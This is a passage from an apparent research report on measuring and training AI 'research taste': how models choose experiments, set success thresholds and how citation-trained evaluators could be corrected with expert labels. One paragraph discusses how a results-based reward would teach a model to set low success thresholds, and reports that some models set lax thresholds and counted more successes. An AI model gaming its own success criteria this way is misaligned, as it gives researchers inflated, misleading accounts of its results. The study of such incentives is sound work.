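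All of this depends on somebody having chosen the task and its score. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking problems in their definition of research taste but don't measure it. This limitation comes from the method, which ranks experiments by their scores on the same task. An experiment that reduces a language model's errors by 3% and one that makes an image model 5% faster have no common scale, and no further experiment will show which question mattered more. Many worthwhile questions, such as why a training method works at all, have no obvious score.

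In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell models how they would calculate the score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The tasks may also reward competent adjustment more than originality. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

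Kanke gave models more freedom, letting six of them read seven recent papers on language processing and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each one, the model set a threshold for success, estimated the chance of reaching it and ranked the experiment against its other proposals. Coding agents then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, so the study could compare the models' choices with the results.

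The models' top choices matched the auditors' top choice more often than random picks did. But Kanke found no evidence that they did better than picking whichever experiment the model had written first. The auditors were also language models, so this measures agreement between AI systems, not value to researchers.

If the model chooses the question, a results-based reward would teach it to set low thresholds for success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set strict thresholds that allowed for statistical uncertainty, and reached them in 25% of their sound experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did this, and reached theirs in 52%. Four sets of experiments all supported the same hypothesis, but three counted as successes because their threshold was 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. The reward would also discourage original work, because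 experiments that reviewers considered less obvious reached their thresholds less often.

Rewarding accurate forecasts instead would remove the incentive to set low thresholds, but a generator could then propose experiments with predictable outcomes. To prevent this, a developer would also have to reward important questions, and judging importance again requires someone's opinion or a proxy such as citations.

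### Combining targets

Since these targets fail in different ways, combining them could work better than using any one alone. Tests so far cover only a small part of what is possible.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Train on several outcomes together | Zhu and colleagues found higher accuracy than with one outcome at a time, but did not control for the amount of data |
| Let a tier-trained model handle confident cases and people handle the rest | Gong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on confident cases, but did not test the full procedure |
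| Let people set the task and a model choose the experiments | Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with existing models, but did not train any on the results |
| Train on citations, then correct with expert labels | None of the studies described here tested this |

Gong and colleagues also calculated that, in management, a model and a panel of editors would together reach 77.5% accuracy if some rule always picked the right answer whenever either of them had it. No real rule can do this, because it would have to know the answer in advance. The figure shows only that the model and the editors made different mistakes, so combining them could improve accuracy.

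Correcting a citation-trained evaluator with expert labels is the most natural design for research judgment, because each source supplies what the other lacks. Citations provide enough examples to teach a model about a whole field. A few hundred expert comparisons are too few for that, but they can reveal where the evaluator is biased. The correction could work as follows:

1. Train an evaluator on citation pairs.
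2. Choose a suspected bias, such as a preference for a fashionable technique.
3. Find pairs of ideas that the evaluator scores equally, where only one idea uses the technique.
4. Ask experts, who don't see the scores, which idea in each pair is more worth pursuing.
5. If they consistently prefer the idea without the technique, lower the evaluator's scores for ideas that use it, and repeat the test on new pairs.

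If the evaluator had no such bias, the experts should choose the idea with the technique about half the time. If they choose it only 35% of the time, about 85 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the *TASTE* project's rate of about an hour per pair, testing each suspected bias would take roughly 85 hours of expert time, which a well-funded laboratory could easily afford.

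The method finds only the biases that somebody thinks to test for, and it can't correct errors that the experts share. If both the citation record and the panel favour a fashionable technique, the evaluator will pass the test despite sharing that bias. If the corrected evaluator were used as a reward model, experts would also have to keep judging samples of the generator's newest ideas, so that the developer could stop training if the evaluator's scores rose but the experts' did not.
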